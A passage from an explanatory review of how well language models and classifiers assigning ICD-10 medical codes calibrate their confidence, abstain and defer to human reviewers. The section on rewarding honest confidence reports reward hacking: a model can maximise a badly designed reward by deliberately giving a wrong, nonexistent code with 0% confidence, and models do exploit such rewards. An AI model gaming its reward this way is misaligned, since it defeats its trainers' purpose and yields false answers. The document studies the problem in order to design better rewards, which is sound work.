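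In one experiment, a program trained to predict when a language model would help made medical coding more accurate. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigned three-character ICD-10 categories to short diagnoses written in Russian. The system's classifier alone was right 74.3% of the time. Letting a language model choose among the classifier's top ten categories for every diagnosis raised this to 80.4%. When the program chose which diagnoses to send to the language model, it sent only 32% of them, and accuracy rose to 82.1%. Sending fewer helped because the language model sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

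### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model assigns 100 codes. It gives 60 of them 95% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 codes 70% confidence, and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

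The choice of bins affects the result. A wide bin can combine overconfident and underconfident answers, whose errors then cancel out.

Even a perfect ECE doesn't mean the scores are useful. The model in the example was right on 74 of its 100 codes. If it had given each code a confidence of 74%, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used the scores to decide which codes to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always states its overall accuracy.

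### Why long code lists make bad scores look good

The problem is much worse when a classifier scores a whole code list. Suppose the list has 16,000 codes and the average record requires 15 of them. A program that never reads the record could give every code the base rate, 15/16,000, or about 0.09%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, because that share of the codes is right on average.

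A classifier that reads the record might assign 20 codes with 90% confidence each. If only 12 (60%) are right, it is overconfident by 30 points on those codes. It gives each of the other 15,980 codes a score of about 0.02%, which is accurate because only three of them are right. The 20 assigned codes make up 0.125% of the list, so the 30-point error adds only 0.04 points to the ECE. By this measure the classifier looks almost perfectly calibrated, though slightly worse than the program that ignores the record.

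The same distortion appears in the results of Gomes and colleagues. One of their classifiers had an average calibration error of 2.7 points on the 50 most common codes in a set of hospital records. The same design had an error of 0.14 points on a list of 3,681 codes, about 19 times lower, even though its micro F1 fell from 73.9% to 60.9%. The longer list is harder to code from, but it contains far more codes that are obviously wrong for any given record, and these lower the average error.

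One remedy is to measure calibration only on the codes the system assigns or ranks highest. *Labels in Extremes* (Ullah et al., 2024) tested classifiers on tasks with very long label lists, none of them medical coding. For one classifier on European Union legal documents, the calibration error was 0.05 across all labels and 9.25 on the five highest-scoring labels for each document.

Measuring the assigned codes separately also reveals errors that come from the selection itself. Suppose half of a hospital's records are of type 1 and half of type 2:

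| | Score for code A | A is right | Score for code B | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Type 2 | 70% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Code A's score of 70% is calibrated, because A is right for 70% of all records. But if the system assigns each record only the higher-scoring code, it will assign A only to type 2 records, where A is right 60% of the time. The 70% score is then overconfident, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

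Researchers can also divide codes into frequency bands so that common codes don't hide errors on rare ones, but this also needs care. The table shows calibration errors, in percentage points, for two of Gomes and colleagues' classifiers on the longer list. The weaker classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each record, while the stronger one read up to 8,192 and compared the text with synonyms for each code.

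| Classifier | Macro F1 | Error, rarest 10% of codes | Error, middle 10% | Error, commonest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 11.0% | 0.009 | 0.06 | 1.52 |
| Stronger | 28.0% | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The weaker classifier appears better calibrated on rare codes, probably because a code that almost never occurs almost always deserves a score near zero, so a classifier that ignores it does well. Within each band, researchers should therefore look only at the codes the system assigned.

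Ranking has to be measured separately from calibration. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would get 50%, and so would the program that gives every code 0.09%. AUROC is misleadingly high on long lists of codes, because most wrong codes are clearly wrong. The weaker classifier above had a micro AUROC of 95.7% but a micro F1 of only 44.5%. To find out whether scores can guide a reviewer, researchers should compare the scores of right and wrong codes among those the system assigned.

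### Correcting a classifier's scores

If a classifier's scores are too high or too low, developers can adjust them without retraining it. A common method is isotonic regression, which uses records with known codes to estimate how often the codes given each score are correct. A higher original score never gets a lower corrected score.

Suppose a classifier gave a code one of four scores, each on the same number of records:

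| Original score | Right in practice | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 45% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

The second and third rows are out of order, since codes scored at 80% were right less often than those scored at 70%. The method merges the two rows and gives both their average, 45%.

In *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments*, Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate confidence correction for each ICD-10 code, using clinic notes from a hospital in Taipei. Calibration error fell for 73% of the codes, and the average error fell from 0.083 to 0.076 points. But the average F1 per note also fell, and so did the share of required codes that appeared among the classifier's top five. At the strictest confidence threshold, the correction did help the researchers pick out notes that the classifier had coded perfectly.

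The separate corrections probably explain the lower scores. The researchers fitted them on 4,323 notes, in which each code occurred about seven times on average. With so few examples, isotonic regression can fit chance patterns in the data. Separate corrections can also change the order of the codes for a patient. If one code's correction lowers 80% to 45% and another's leaves 60% unchanged, the second code then ranks above the first.

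Ullah and Zhang's team instead fitted one correction for all labels. This kept the labels in the same order, so precision among the top labels did not change, while calibration error fell almost to zero in many of their tests. But a shared correction can't fix a classifier that is overconfident about rare codes and underconfident about common ones. When examples are scarce, developers can use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers and so is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

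Gomes and colleagues tried to improve calibration during training by teaching their classifier to estimate how common each code was across groups of records, as well as to code each record. This lowered the average error slightly on the 50-code list, from 2.8 to 2.6 points with the better version, but not on the longer list.

Kopanichuk and colleagues also checked the calibration of the part of their classifier that predicts the first letter of the code. Its confidence was higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, but did not match its accuracy at every confidence level. They advise against treating the raw score as a probability without further validation.

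### Stated confidence on medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The table shows four of them, all now outdated.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
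| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Any confident model that is usually right would have small calibration errors like these. For example, a model that was right 88.6% of the time and always stated 95% confidence would have an ECE of 6.4 points. The average error across models also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

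Harder questions are a better test, because a model's confidence should fall with its accuracy. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, on three sets of questions about medical images. The last column is the accuracy plus the calibration error, which equals the model's average stated confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

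| Question set | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 14.6 | 63% | 85% |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 44.5 | 53% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 65.6 | 49% | 89% |

Accuracy fell by two thirds, but stated confidence hardly changed. On the hardest questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), other small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models may do better. In Boie and colleagues' test, GPT-5 did better than its smaller versions.

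Token probabilities are sometimes more accurate than the confidence a model states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,487 exam questions using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Token probabilities had the lower score for every model, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (0.09 versus 0.10).

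But *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) found that stated confidence was the steadier signal in simulated medical consultations. For Llama 3.1, some measures based on token probabilities had correlations with accuracy above 0.96 on one dataset but below 0.52 on two others. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the two signals. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that changing the measurement method can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

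In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared ways of estimating a model's confidence and found that repeated sampling did best. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions, drew ten answers to each, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the four options. On questions about obstetrics and gynecology, a small Llama model was right only about half the time, but its confidence scores had an AUROC of about 93%. The scores would have been very good for choosing which answers to check, although they were poorly calibrated as probabilities.

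These results may not carry over to medical coding. An exam answer is one of four letters, so the model can compare all the options, and the probability of a single token is the probability of the whole answer. A diagnosis code is one of about 70,000 and takes several tokens to write, and a record may require a dozen codes.

### Thresholds that fail on another model

A hospital might decide to accept any code with at least 80% confidence. That rule was unreliable when Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested it on questions about medical images, using five models, three question sets and two trained predictors of correctness. In 12 of the 28 combinations where the rule accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong, and nothing in the scores indicated which combinations would fail.

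Setting the threshold with about 1,000 labeled questions worked better, but only when each model had its own threshold. On one question set, a hospital could accept 48% to 55% of the answers from each of the three most accurate models while keeping the error rate below 20%. With a single threshold for all five models, it could accept at most 11.5%. The models' accuracy across the three question sets ranged from 31% to 72%, so an answer with a given score was more likely to be correct from some models than from others.

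Neither ECE nor AUROC predicted how many answers a hospital could accept. On the same questions, the predictor with the lowest ECE (3.1 points) allowed it to accept 7.6% of answers, while a simple average of the token probabilities allowed 11.5%. The share it can accept depends on how many errors remain among the most confident answers, but both measures average over all answers.

Local data helped more when the researchers also used them to retrain a predictor. With 1,000 labeled questions, using half for training and half for setting the threshold raised the share of acceptable answers from 6.8% to 37.6%. The original predictor had learned from questions about everyday photographs. By analogy, a hospital would probably need its own coded records, and would need to retrain the predictor and reset the threshold when it changes models.

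### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to state its confidence accurately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reward must be designed carefully. Suppose the reward is minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% gets an average reward of −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it gets 0, the highest possible reward. A coding model could therefore get the highest reward by writing the nonexistent code I12.7 and stating 0% confidence.

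Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The honest model now gets 0.36 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer still gets 0. With this reward, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit badly designed rewards in practice. Their experiments used general knowledge questions and mathematics, not medicine or coding.

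Training can also lower a model's confidence without teaching it which answers are wrong. Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma with a different method that penalized inaccurate confidence directly. On the hardest questions, its calibration error fell from 65.6 to 18.4 points, but its AUROC was only 51%, because the model became less confident about right and wrong answers alike. On the easiest set, AUROC rose from 63% to 93%, but calibration error worsened from 14.6 to 18.4 points.

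### The missing test on medical codes

The closest test of a language model's stated confidence in diagnosis codes comes from psychiatry. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated patients based on real cases, then give diagnoses as ICD-11 codes with high, moderate or low confidence. With ordinary prompting, 15 of the 46 codes given with high confidence were wrong. A more elaborate system, which looked up diagnostic criteria and wrote out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, gave only five codes with high confidence, and all five were right. Five codes are too few to show that its confidence was reliable, since a system that is right 55% of the time would get five in a row about one time in 20. The test also differs from medical coding because the models had to diagnose the patient, whereas a coder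 must report what the doctor has already documented.

Two other coding studies did not measure the confidence of the language models they tested. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* tested 33 models on choosing primary care codes, and its researchers deliberately scored only each model's final choice. Kopanichuk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.0% of their three-character categories right, but they checked calibration only for the classifier.

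Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by asking a model for a confidence score with each code it assigns to a set of professionally coded records. They could then report, separately for common and rare codes, whether the scores match how often the codes are correct and whether correct codes score higher than wrong ones. They should count nonexistent codes separately, since a lookup removes those whatever their score.

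Some systems express uncertainty as a list of possible codes. *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) describes this option, called conformal prediction, for a language-model system that codes data from old clinical trials. Developers use labeled cases to find a score that the correct code reaches 95% of the time. For each new case, the system lists every candidate code that reaches that score. For the patient with kidney disease, the list might be I12.0 and I12.9, so a coder would know to check the stage. The 95% is an average over cases like those used to set the score, and it doesn't apply to each patient. The method also can't include a code that the model never proposed, which is a serious limit when models miss around half of the codes in a hospital record.

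### Confidence when experts disagree

If trained coders disagree about a code, "80% confident" is ambiguous unless "correct" is defined. It could mean an 80% chance that a particular coder would assign the same code, or an 80% chance that an auditor would accept it.

The probability that a specialist would choose a code can be very different from the probability that an auditor would accept it. King and colleagues' five specialists split three to two over the level of one office visit. A model that predicts a single specialist's choice should give the two codes 60% and 40%. If an auditor would accept either code, a model that predicts the result of an audit should give each nearly 100%. Those scores add up to almost 200% because both codes can be acceptable.

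Nearly all calibration studies of coding treat the code a hospital recorded as the correct answer, so they measure the chance of matching one coder, including that coder's mistakes. Schlegel and colleagues compared codes for patients who had a hospital stay and then a clinic visit within a week. In 20% of 493 matched pairs, the two codes belonged to the same category but differed in detail. For example, one patient's code was E78.2 (mixed hyperlipidemia) in the hospital and E78.5 (unspecified hyperlipidemia) at the clinic. The researchers conclude that perhaps 80% of the codes are correct, though these patients may not be typical.

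If a fifth of the recorded codes are wrong, a model that is always right and always states 100% confidence will appear overconfident by 20 points. Recalibrating it against those codes would lower its scores to 80%. Those scores would correctly predict how often it matches the hospital's codes but understate how often it is right. They could also be wrong at another hospital, where the coders make different mistakes.

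Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in their study of teachers' messages. Pairs of human coders overlapped by 52% on average, while models and humans overlapped by only 30%. By that measure, the models deserved much less confidence than the humans. But an expert who compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them preferred the human's answer 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The study relied on a single expert and did not involve medicine, where written rules settle more disagreements.

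To estimate the chance of passing an audit, a hospital would need auditors' decisions on a random sample of its codes, not just on those that looked suspicious. Even a good estimate would apply only to codes the system assigned, because an auditor who checks whether the record supports each submitted code does not look for missing ones.

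## Do models abstain when they should?

Language models rarely abstain when they should. On medical exam questions, they tend to answer even when essential facts are missing, and some prompts that make them decline more often also make them withhold many correct answers. Nobody appears to have measured whether a model that assigns medical codes declines to give the codes it would otherwise get wrong. Medical coders also have ways to express doubt, such as "unspecified" codes, which models can misuse.

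### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt and simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

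| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 70% sure of N18.4 should give the code at t = 0.5 but abstain at t = 0.9, where it should give the code only if it is more than 90% sure.

The first row is plain accuracy scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess, and they propose stating the threshold in the prompt. They use an equivalent version of the rule in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t.

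### Exam questions with missing facts

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on multiple-choice questions from two medical collections. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key detail removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by how many answers a model had to keep for the right one to be among them 90% of the time.

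Giving models the option to abstain raised their uncertainty and abstention far more than removing key details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Alibaba's Qwen models abstained slightly less with their built-in reasoning turned on.

Part of this result follows from the design. A model can't abstain on a multiple-choice question that doesn't offer the option, and adding a fifth option can by itself lengthen the list of plausible answers. The comparison shows that a model needs a way to abstain, but it doesn't show that the model abstains in the right cases.

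Human annotators checked that second point on a sample of questions with missing details. They judged that the model should abstain on 77.6% of the questions, but it abstained on only 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, they agreed 71.4% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 49 questions, in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them appropriately.

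Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining on randomly chosen questions would have been appropriate 77.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model's abstentions were. The sample may be too small to show a real difference, but it gives no evidence that the model chose which questions to decline better than chance.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". They told the models that the choice was safety-critical and had consequences for patients. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

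A coding model is in much the same situation when a search returns ten candidate codes and none is correct. If it behaves as the models did on these exams, it will pick one of the ten.

### Telling the model what errors cost

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. Their prompt includes a request for a confidence score, principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the model's confidence in its answer, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p), which is above 0.4 when the model is more than 70% sure.

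One study used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. The last two columns show scores calculated from the rounded counts using the scoring rule above. Abstaining on every question would score 0.

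| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45 | 52 | 3 | −7 | −423 |
| Told to write "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 17 | −31 |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 | 16 | −144 |
| Software keeps the most confident answers | 38 | 18 | 44 | 20 | −124 |

A simple instruction to admit uncertainty cut the wrong answers from 52 to 6. It made the model decline 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. With the I-CALM prompt, those figures were 64% and 19%.

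At t = 0.9, every method scored worse than never answering. The prompts may still be useful, since they were not designed for such a strict rule, but the result shows that a large drop in errors can still leave too many for a task where errors have serious consequences.

The simple instruction also had unpredictable effects. A small Llama model given this instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right better than the best alternative that answered as many questions. For GPT-5 mini, though, ranking answers by stated confidence did slightly better. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect, and that asking for a confidence score kept models from abstaining indiscriminately.

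### Stated thresholds that models ignore

A model that follows Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule should abstain more as the threshold rises. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts included the rule, and half of them also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 factual questions.

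| Stated threshold | Rule only | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less at the strictest threshold. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, but across five thresholds the models failed to do this on about 14% of the questions on average, and one model failed on 40%.

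Moon also removed the need for the model to estimate its own accuracy. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. The small models still barely responded to the threshold, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only problem.

Training did not reliably fix this. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but it answered over 90% when also instructed to reply in a few words.

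Larger models may follow the rule better. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. A hospital that writes "give a code only if you are 90% sure" in its prompt therefore can't assume the resulting codes are 90% accurate. It would have to check them against coded records, or have software apply the threshold to a tested confidence score.

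### Abstaining silently

These experiments use questions with a single answer, so an abstention is visible. A patient record can need a dozen codes, and a model can abstain on one of them by leaving it out. If it writes only I12.9 for the patient with hypertension and stage 4 kidney disease, nobody can tell whether it overlooked the stage or withheld N18.4 because of low confidence. A reviewer needs to know, because a withheld code gives them a specific question to check.

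A model needs to be able to decline individual codes, because declining whole records isn't practical. If a model gives a record 12 codes, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is only 28%. A model that declined every record with a likely error would decline most of them, even though nine out of ten codes were correct.

The usual scores for coding also reward guessing. F1 is twice the number of right codes divided by the number of assigned codes plus the number of required codes. Adding a code with probability p of being right adds 2p on average to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1, pooled over many records, whenever p is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 60% gains from adding any code with more than a 30% chance of being right, although up to 70% of such codes will be wrong. Scoring by recall alone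 rewards adding any code that could be right.

Telling a model to leave out codes with unclear support does not by itself prevent extra codes. When Soni and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, it still produced many, and its output didn't show which of the missing codes it had considered. Users could ask the model for a second list of conditions it considered but did not code, with a reason for each.

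### Options to decline in coding systems

Software that links medical phrases to codes has long included a way to decline to assign one. The system in *BERT-based Ranking for Biomedical Entity Normalization* (2019) returns "NIL" if its search finds no candidates or if the best candidate scores below a learned threshold. *UMCR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model can reject every candidate by calling an "unlink" tool, which requires a reason.

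Born and colleagues allowed a string of zeros in their retrieval prompt for the same purpose, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model used it when it should have.

Other prompts encourage the model to answer. In one configuration, Yock and colleagues gave models suggestions from the classifier PLM-ICD and told them to verify each suggested code and submit it "unless the note clearly contradicts the code". But a note can fail to support a diagnosis without contradicting it. If a classifier suggests sleep apnea and the note never mentions sleep, the note doesn't contradict the code, but a coder would need documentation before assigning it.

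Zong and colleagues' two-step method would suit medical coding well. Researchers could let a model decline individual codes, then make it guess each declined code and compare the guesses with professional coding. If the guesses were wrong much more often than the codes the model gave freely, its abstentions would be useful. Codes it omitted without declining would need a separate count.

### How coders express doubt

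Coders seldom have to choose between a precise diagnosis and no code at all. The current rules are in CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the parent agency of NCHS. They give coders three ways to handle incomplete information:

- **An unspecified code.** If the doctor has diagnosed pneumonia but the record doesn't identify the type, the coder can report pneumonia of unspecified type. The coder commits to the disease and abstains on the detail.
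- **A symptom code.** If a visit ends without a definite diagnosis, the coder can report the cough or fever. The coder commits to what the doctor observed and abstains on the cause.
- **A query.** If the record is contradictory or unclear, the coder asks the doctor and postpones the decision.

Coders use an "other specified" code when the record describes a condition precisely but the list has no code for it. The code looks similar to an unspecified one but does not indicate doubt. A model that confuses the two misreports whether the detail is missing from the record or from the code list.

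Hospital coders also have an official way to record that something is unknown. For most diagnoses on an inpatient claim, they mark whether the patient had the condition on admission. Besides Y for yes and N for no, they can enter U if the record doesn't show which, or W if the doctor can't determine it clinically. A model's abstentions would be more useful with the same distinction, because better documentation can resolve a U but not necessarily a W. CDC restricts U to very limited circumstances and encourages coders to ask the doctor instead.

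### "Probable" diagnoses

A doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis is different from a coder's or a model's uncertainty about what is in the record. If a doctor is unsure whether a patient has pneumonia and writes "probable pneumonia", a model can still identify those words with complete confidence. The correct code then depends on where the doctor treated the patient.

For a hospital inpatient, the coder reports pneumonia even if the doctor's wording at discharge is uncertain. CDC's rule covers "probable", "suspected", "likely", "questionable", "possible", "still to be ruled out", "compatible with", "consistent with" and similar terms. CDC reasons that the tests and initial treatment most closely match those for the established diagnosis.

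For a clinic patient, the coder reports only what the doctor is sure of, such as symptoms or abnormal test results.

| Doctor's final wording | Hospital inpatient | Clinic patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| "Cough, probable pneumonia" | pneumonia | cough |
| "Cough, pneumonia ruled out" | cough | cough |
| "Fever, suspected HIV" | fever | fever |

The last row is an exception to the inpatient rule. Coders report HIV only if the doctor has confirmed it, but the doctor's statement counts as confirmation even if the record contains no test result. Similar exceptions apply to Zika and COVID-19.

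Small differences in wording can reverse the result. Coders record pneumonia for an inpatient if the diagnosis is "still to be ruled out", but not if it is "ruled out". The guidelines don't class "borderline" as an uncertain term, so coders treat a borderline diagnosis as confirmed in both inpatient and outpatient settings, unless the classification has a specific entry for it, as it does for borderline diabetes.

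When a doctor is uncertain about a diagnosis, a model that always abstained would miss required codes for inpatients, while one that always coded the named disease would add unsupported codes for outpatients.

### When hedges disappear

Coding systems often have a model summarize a record or list its diagnoses before choosing codes. If that first step turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the next step can't apply the outpatient rule correctly.

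Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings, each with a phrase that shows how certain the writer was, such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then summarized the documents for other clinicians. In a second version of the task, the researchers prompted the models to preserve uncertain statements. The table gives the range across the three models.

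| | Ordinary prompt | Told to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that remained in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Of those, rewritten as definite | 38–42% | 24–29% |

The models very rarely made a finding sound less certain than the original. They did worse when rewriting the documents in plain language for patients, a task that matters less for coding.

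The figures are approximate because software extracted the findings and phrases, and human reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. About a third of the findings were plain denials, such as "no pneumonia", so the results don't measure the loss of hedges alone. The study didn't assign codes, so it doesn't show how many wrong codes would result.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the researchers asked it directly how certain a finding was. It chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time, which suggests that it can often recognize a hedge that it would drop from a summary. A coding system could therefore record the certainty of each diagnosis in a separate field, along with the doctor's exact words and whether the patient was an inpatient. Software could then apply the inpatient or outpatient rule without relying on a summary.

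### Justified and unjustified unspecified codes

An unspecified code is appropriate only if the record really lacks the detail. For example, N18.9, chronic kidney disease of unspecified stage, can be right or wrong depending on the rest of the chart:

| What the chart contains | Is N18.9 appropriate? |
|---|---|
| "Chronic kidney disease", with no stage anywhere | Yes |
| No stage in the discharge summary, but "stage 4" in the kidney specialist's note | No, the code is N18.4 |
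| Kidney test results, but no stage from a doctor | Yes, though a query could supply the stage |
| "Stage 3" in one doctor's note and "stage 4" in another's | No, the coder should ask the doctor |

In the third row, a model might infer the stage from the test results and assign N18.4. That code would be unsupported even if it were medically correct, because coders base a diagnosis code on the doctor's statement, not on their own reading of laboratory values.

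In the second row, the model missed the stage recorded in the chart, but its answer looks cautious. N18.9 is a real code and describes the patient's disease accurately, so it would pass a lookup and could easily pass a quick review. To catch the error, a reviewer or program has to search the whole chart for the stage, because the passage that the model quotes in support of N18.9 may not mention it.

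CDC is stricter about recording which side of the body is affected. Coders should rarely use a code for an unspecified side. If the patient's doctor didn't document the side, coders can take it from another clinician's notes. If the notes conflict, they must ask the doctor.

A high rate of unspecified codes can mean that the charts lack detail or that the model missed it. Researchers could separate the two by having coders check, for each unspecified code, whether the chart contained the missing detail. The share of charts that contained it would measure how often the model's unspecified codes result from poor reading.

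### Asking the doctor

Querying the doctor can resolve doubts that rereading the chart can't, but it takes the doctor's time. *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information*, a study of Canadian coders, found that urban hospitals strongly discouraged coders from returning unclear charts to doctors, although national standards recommend it. When coders can't ask, an unspecified code may reflect hospital policy as much as the patient's record.

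Cohen and colleagues had a language model write such queries. They instructed it to ask the single question that would most improve a draft set of codes, or to abstain if no question would help. Abstaining here means not asking the doctor a question, so a model that abstains too readily leaves errors in place.

The prompt also limits the model to finding missing diagnoses and diagnoses without enough detail. It doesn't cover unsupported codes. For the patient with kidney disease, it could lead to a question about the stage, but not about whether the patient has a condition already on the list.

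In some cases, the only correct response under the guidelines is to query the doctor. For example, doctors use the word "urosepsis" loosely, the index has no default code for it, and CDC requires the coder to ask what the doctor meant. A model that assigns any code from that word alone is wrong. Researchers could test abstention with cases like this, and with charts that conflict about which side of the body is affected, without relying on experts' opinions about when a model should decline.

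## How much error does human review of uncertain codes remove?

In three studies, sending the least certain 20% to 30% of answers to a human reviewer would have removed about 60% to 70% of the errors. None of them involved assigning diagnosis codes to a whole patient record. The figures also assume that reviewers correct every error they see, but in an experiment with 259 clinicians, those who saw a wrong AI prediction made the right decision only half the time. Reviewers also see only the codes the model wrote, so this kind of review doesn't find missing codes.

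### Coverage and selective risk

In a deferral system, a model scores its own answers and a reviewer handles every answer that scores below a threshold. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a test of AI models on brain scans, uses two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

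Suppose a model assigns ten codes. In each row, the last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the system releases that code and all those above it.

| Confidence | Code is right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 96% | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 92% | no | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | yes | 50% | 20% |
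| 85% | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 70% | no | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 50% | no | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk-coverage curve. With a threshold of 80%, the reviewer gets three codes, two of them wrong, but the system releases the wrong code that had 92% confidence. Raising the threshold to 96% sends that code to the reviewer too, along with three more that were correct.

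The curve requires confidence scores that differ. If a model gives all ten codes 90% confidence, the only options are to release them all or review them all. *Answer or Defer?* points out that no threshold can split such a tie. This matters because language models often give most of their answers the same high confidence.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports a measured curve for hospital encounters in MIMIC-IV, where a system decided which encounters could skip manual review. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

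| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong and released, per 100 encounters |
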